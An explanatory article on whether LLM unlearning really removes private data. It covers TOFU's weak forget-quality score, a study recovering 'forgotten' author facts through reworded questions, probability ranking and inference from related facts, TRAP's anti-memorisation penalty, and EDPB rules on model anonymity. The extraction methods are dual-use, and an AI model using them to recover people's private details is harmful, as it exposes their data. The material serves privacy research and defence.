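The usual benchmark, TOFU, has 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher fine-tunes one model on all 4,000 answers, then uses an unlearning method to try to make it forget a few of the authors. The researcher also fine-tunes a second model without those authors, to see how a model behaves if it never had their data. For each question about a forgotten author, a program compares the probability each model gives to some wrong answers with the probability it gives to the right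 one. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models on this comparison, and anything above 0.05 counts as success.

A high p-value does not prove that the two models are alike. The smallest version of the test has 40 questions, so it detects a difference only if the two score distributions are about 30 percentage points apart at some point. The score also depends on prepared answers, so it does not show what the model would write.

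A model's written answers can also be a misleading test of whether it has forgotten data. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model scored 100% for forgetting because it answered questions about people's postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers then recovered 97% of the postcodes from the model's probabilities. Similarly, greedy decoding missed the 2019 canary, even though it ranked first among a billion possible numbers.

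A model can retain information it can no longer use, even when nobody is trying to hide that information. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model a series of facts by repeating statements of them. Facts that the model could no longer give in answer to questions still kept about 69% of the original rise in their log-probability.

### The 84.3% figure

The figure comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft Research describes in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026). The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on all the TOFU authors. They then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors, who were covered by 40 questions. A second language model reworded each question in eight styles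 and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Answers counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO (also rewards a plausible false answer) | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO (a simpler version of NPO) | 0.999 | 74.7% |
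| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

The 84.3% result came from the method that also did worst on the ordinary test. The other methods did better, but even NPO lowered the rate by only about 15 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues also tried two methods that change only what the model receives with each question, not its parameters. The forget quality of these methods fell below 0.01 when there were 20 authors to forget instead of two.

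The percentages probably overstate how much the models retained. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the automatic scoring on only seven. In one disagreement, an answer scored 0.739 even though it described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. The main printed example is also weak evidence, because the model could have guessed from the name that an author called Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The paper reports no matched comparison with a model that had never trained on the two authors, so readers can't tell what share of the 84.3% was guesswork.

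Some of the recovery was clearly real, however. When asked how the professions of one invented author's parents had influenced his writing, a model repeated the training answer word for word. That answer was a long sentence mentioning his father's artistic skills and his mother's expertise in sociology, so it is very unlikely to have been a guess. The study is good evidence that a high forget quality does not make a fact hard to recover, but it gives a poor estimate of how often recovery works. It also covers only one small model and no real people.

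The researchers also asked the questions in seven other languages, without the rewording, and counted only 2.95% of answers as leaks. That figure is not comparable with the table because it uses a different measure, based on overlapping words. Relying on the low rate would also be unwise, since *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting in one language can carry over poorly to others, especially those with a different script.

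### Did the model keep the fact, or did the test supply it?

According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), attacks on unlearned models often add information to the model, so a successful recovery may partly reflect what the attack added. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about one popular kind of attack. Prompts found by search also added information when they made Llama 2 produce a remark from after its training.

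The objection is much weaker against tests that only read the model's probabilities. Anthropic ran such a test on 23 models that had undergone unlearning to remove hacking knowledge, and 14 still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had previously got right, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Hacking knowledge is very different from personal data, but the unlearning methods overlap.

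Even complete removal of a fact may not be enough, because a model can infer it from related facts, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found. For example, a model that no longer links Maren Holt directly to 555-0142 can still infer that the number is Holt's if it retains that Holt is the choir's secretary and that the secretary's number is 555-0142.

### TRAP, a penalty during fine-tuning

Since removal is so unreliable, it may be better to stop a model from memorising private details. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this during fine-tuning without first finding the details. The method cannot fix a model that has already finished training.

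The developer splits the records at random into two halves and trains an ordinary model, the reference, on one half. The model intended for release trains on the other half, with a penalty whenever it gives a token much more probability than the reference does. For each token $x_t$, it minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(x_t) + w\,\max\bigl(0,\; \log p_\theta(x_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - \epsilon\bigr)$$

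where both probabilities take the preceding text into account, $w$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\epsilon$ the permitted lead.

Suppose a clinic splits its patients' notes into two halves and fine-tunes a model on each. Both halves contain phrases such as "chest pain", so both models learn them and the penalty stays at zero. But a patient's phone number appears in only one half. If the reference model gives the number's next digit a probability of 0.1 and the other model gives it 0.8, the penalty applies. With $w = 1$, the penalty exactly cancels the ordinary push to learn the digit, and a larger $w$ reverses that push.

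The researchers tested models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters on student essays containing real personal details, invented job applications, and medical cases with made-up patient identifiers. They measured how well four scores could separate secrets in the training data from similar ones outside it, and judged each model by the worst of the four results. TRAP reduced this worst result to nearly the level of an untrained model, with little loss of accuracy. Differential privacy reached that level only when the model lost most of its gains from fine-tuning. In one test, they hid 20 random numbers in a larger, easier task. An ordinary model memorised the numbers almost perfectly, although its average loss looked normal. TRAP nearly eliminated this memorisation.

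The evaluation of TRAP did not include an attacker who adapts to it, for instance by training their own comparison models, and it did not compare TRAP with scrubbing or unlearning. TRAP has no formal guarantee, and the released model learns from only half the records. The method also assumes that each secret is in only one half. If a patient's number is in notes in both halves, both models can learn it and the penalty may never apply. The reference model has no protection, so the clinic would have to keep it private or delete it.

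### When European law treats a model as anonymous

Whether a model still holds someone's data has legal consequences in Europe, because the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy regulators, explained how this applies to AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024).

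The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if, for every person in the data, the likelihood that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. In its view, consisting of parameters rather than records does not automatically make a model anonymous. Regulators judge each case individually, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including the cost and time involved. The EDPB cites the GPT-2 extraction paper among its evidence that the risk is real.

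This test is stricter than most experiments in this field. It applies to each person, so a low average rate of leakage is not enough. An output filter may reduce what people can obtain through queries, but the EDPB points out that it may do nothing about extraction by someone with direct access to the model. Passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. A model that anyone can download may need to pass harder tests than one that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB does not give a number for "insignificant", so two regulators could reasonably disagree about the same model.

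The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, although it still covers personal data that users type in. If a model is not anonymous and the developer trained it unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or even the model. Regulators must keep the order proportionate, and may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

### What a person who asks for erasure can expect

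The right to erasure applies only under certain conditions, such as when a developer has processed a person's data unlawfully. The law also sometimes allows a developer to use personal data because it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so. In that case, the person can object, and the developer must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

The EDPB does not prescribe a method for removing a person from a trained model. It lists measures that developers can offer beyond their legal duties, such as a way for people to report memorised details and the prompt that produced them, so that the developer can reproduce the leak and try unlearning. It also mentions techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", but current evidence does not show that these techniques work reliably.

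A developer can delete Maren Holt's notice from its stored data, which keeps it out of the next model if no other copies remain. It can also block her number in its own product fairly quickly. Neither step removes the number from the current model or from copies of that model that other people have downloaded. When a developer tells her that it has erased her data, she should ask whether it changed the dataset, the output or the model.

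If the developer did change the model, it can check the result by giving the model the words before her number and ranking all 10,000 possible endings by probability. The true ending should not stand out at either end of the ranking. If it still ranks first, the model still has the number memorised. If it ranks last, the unlearning has gone too far, and an attacker who knows this can find the number by starting from the bottom of the list.
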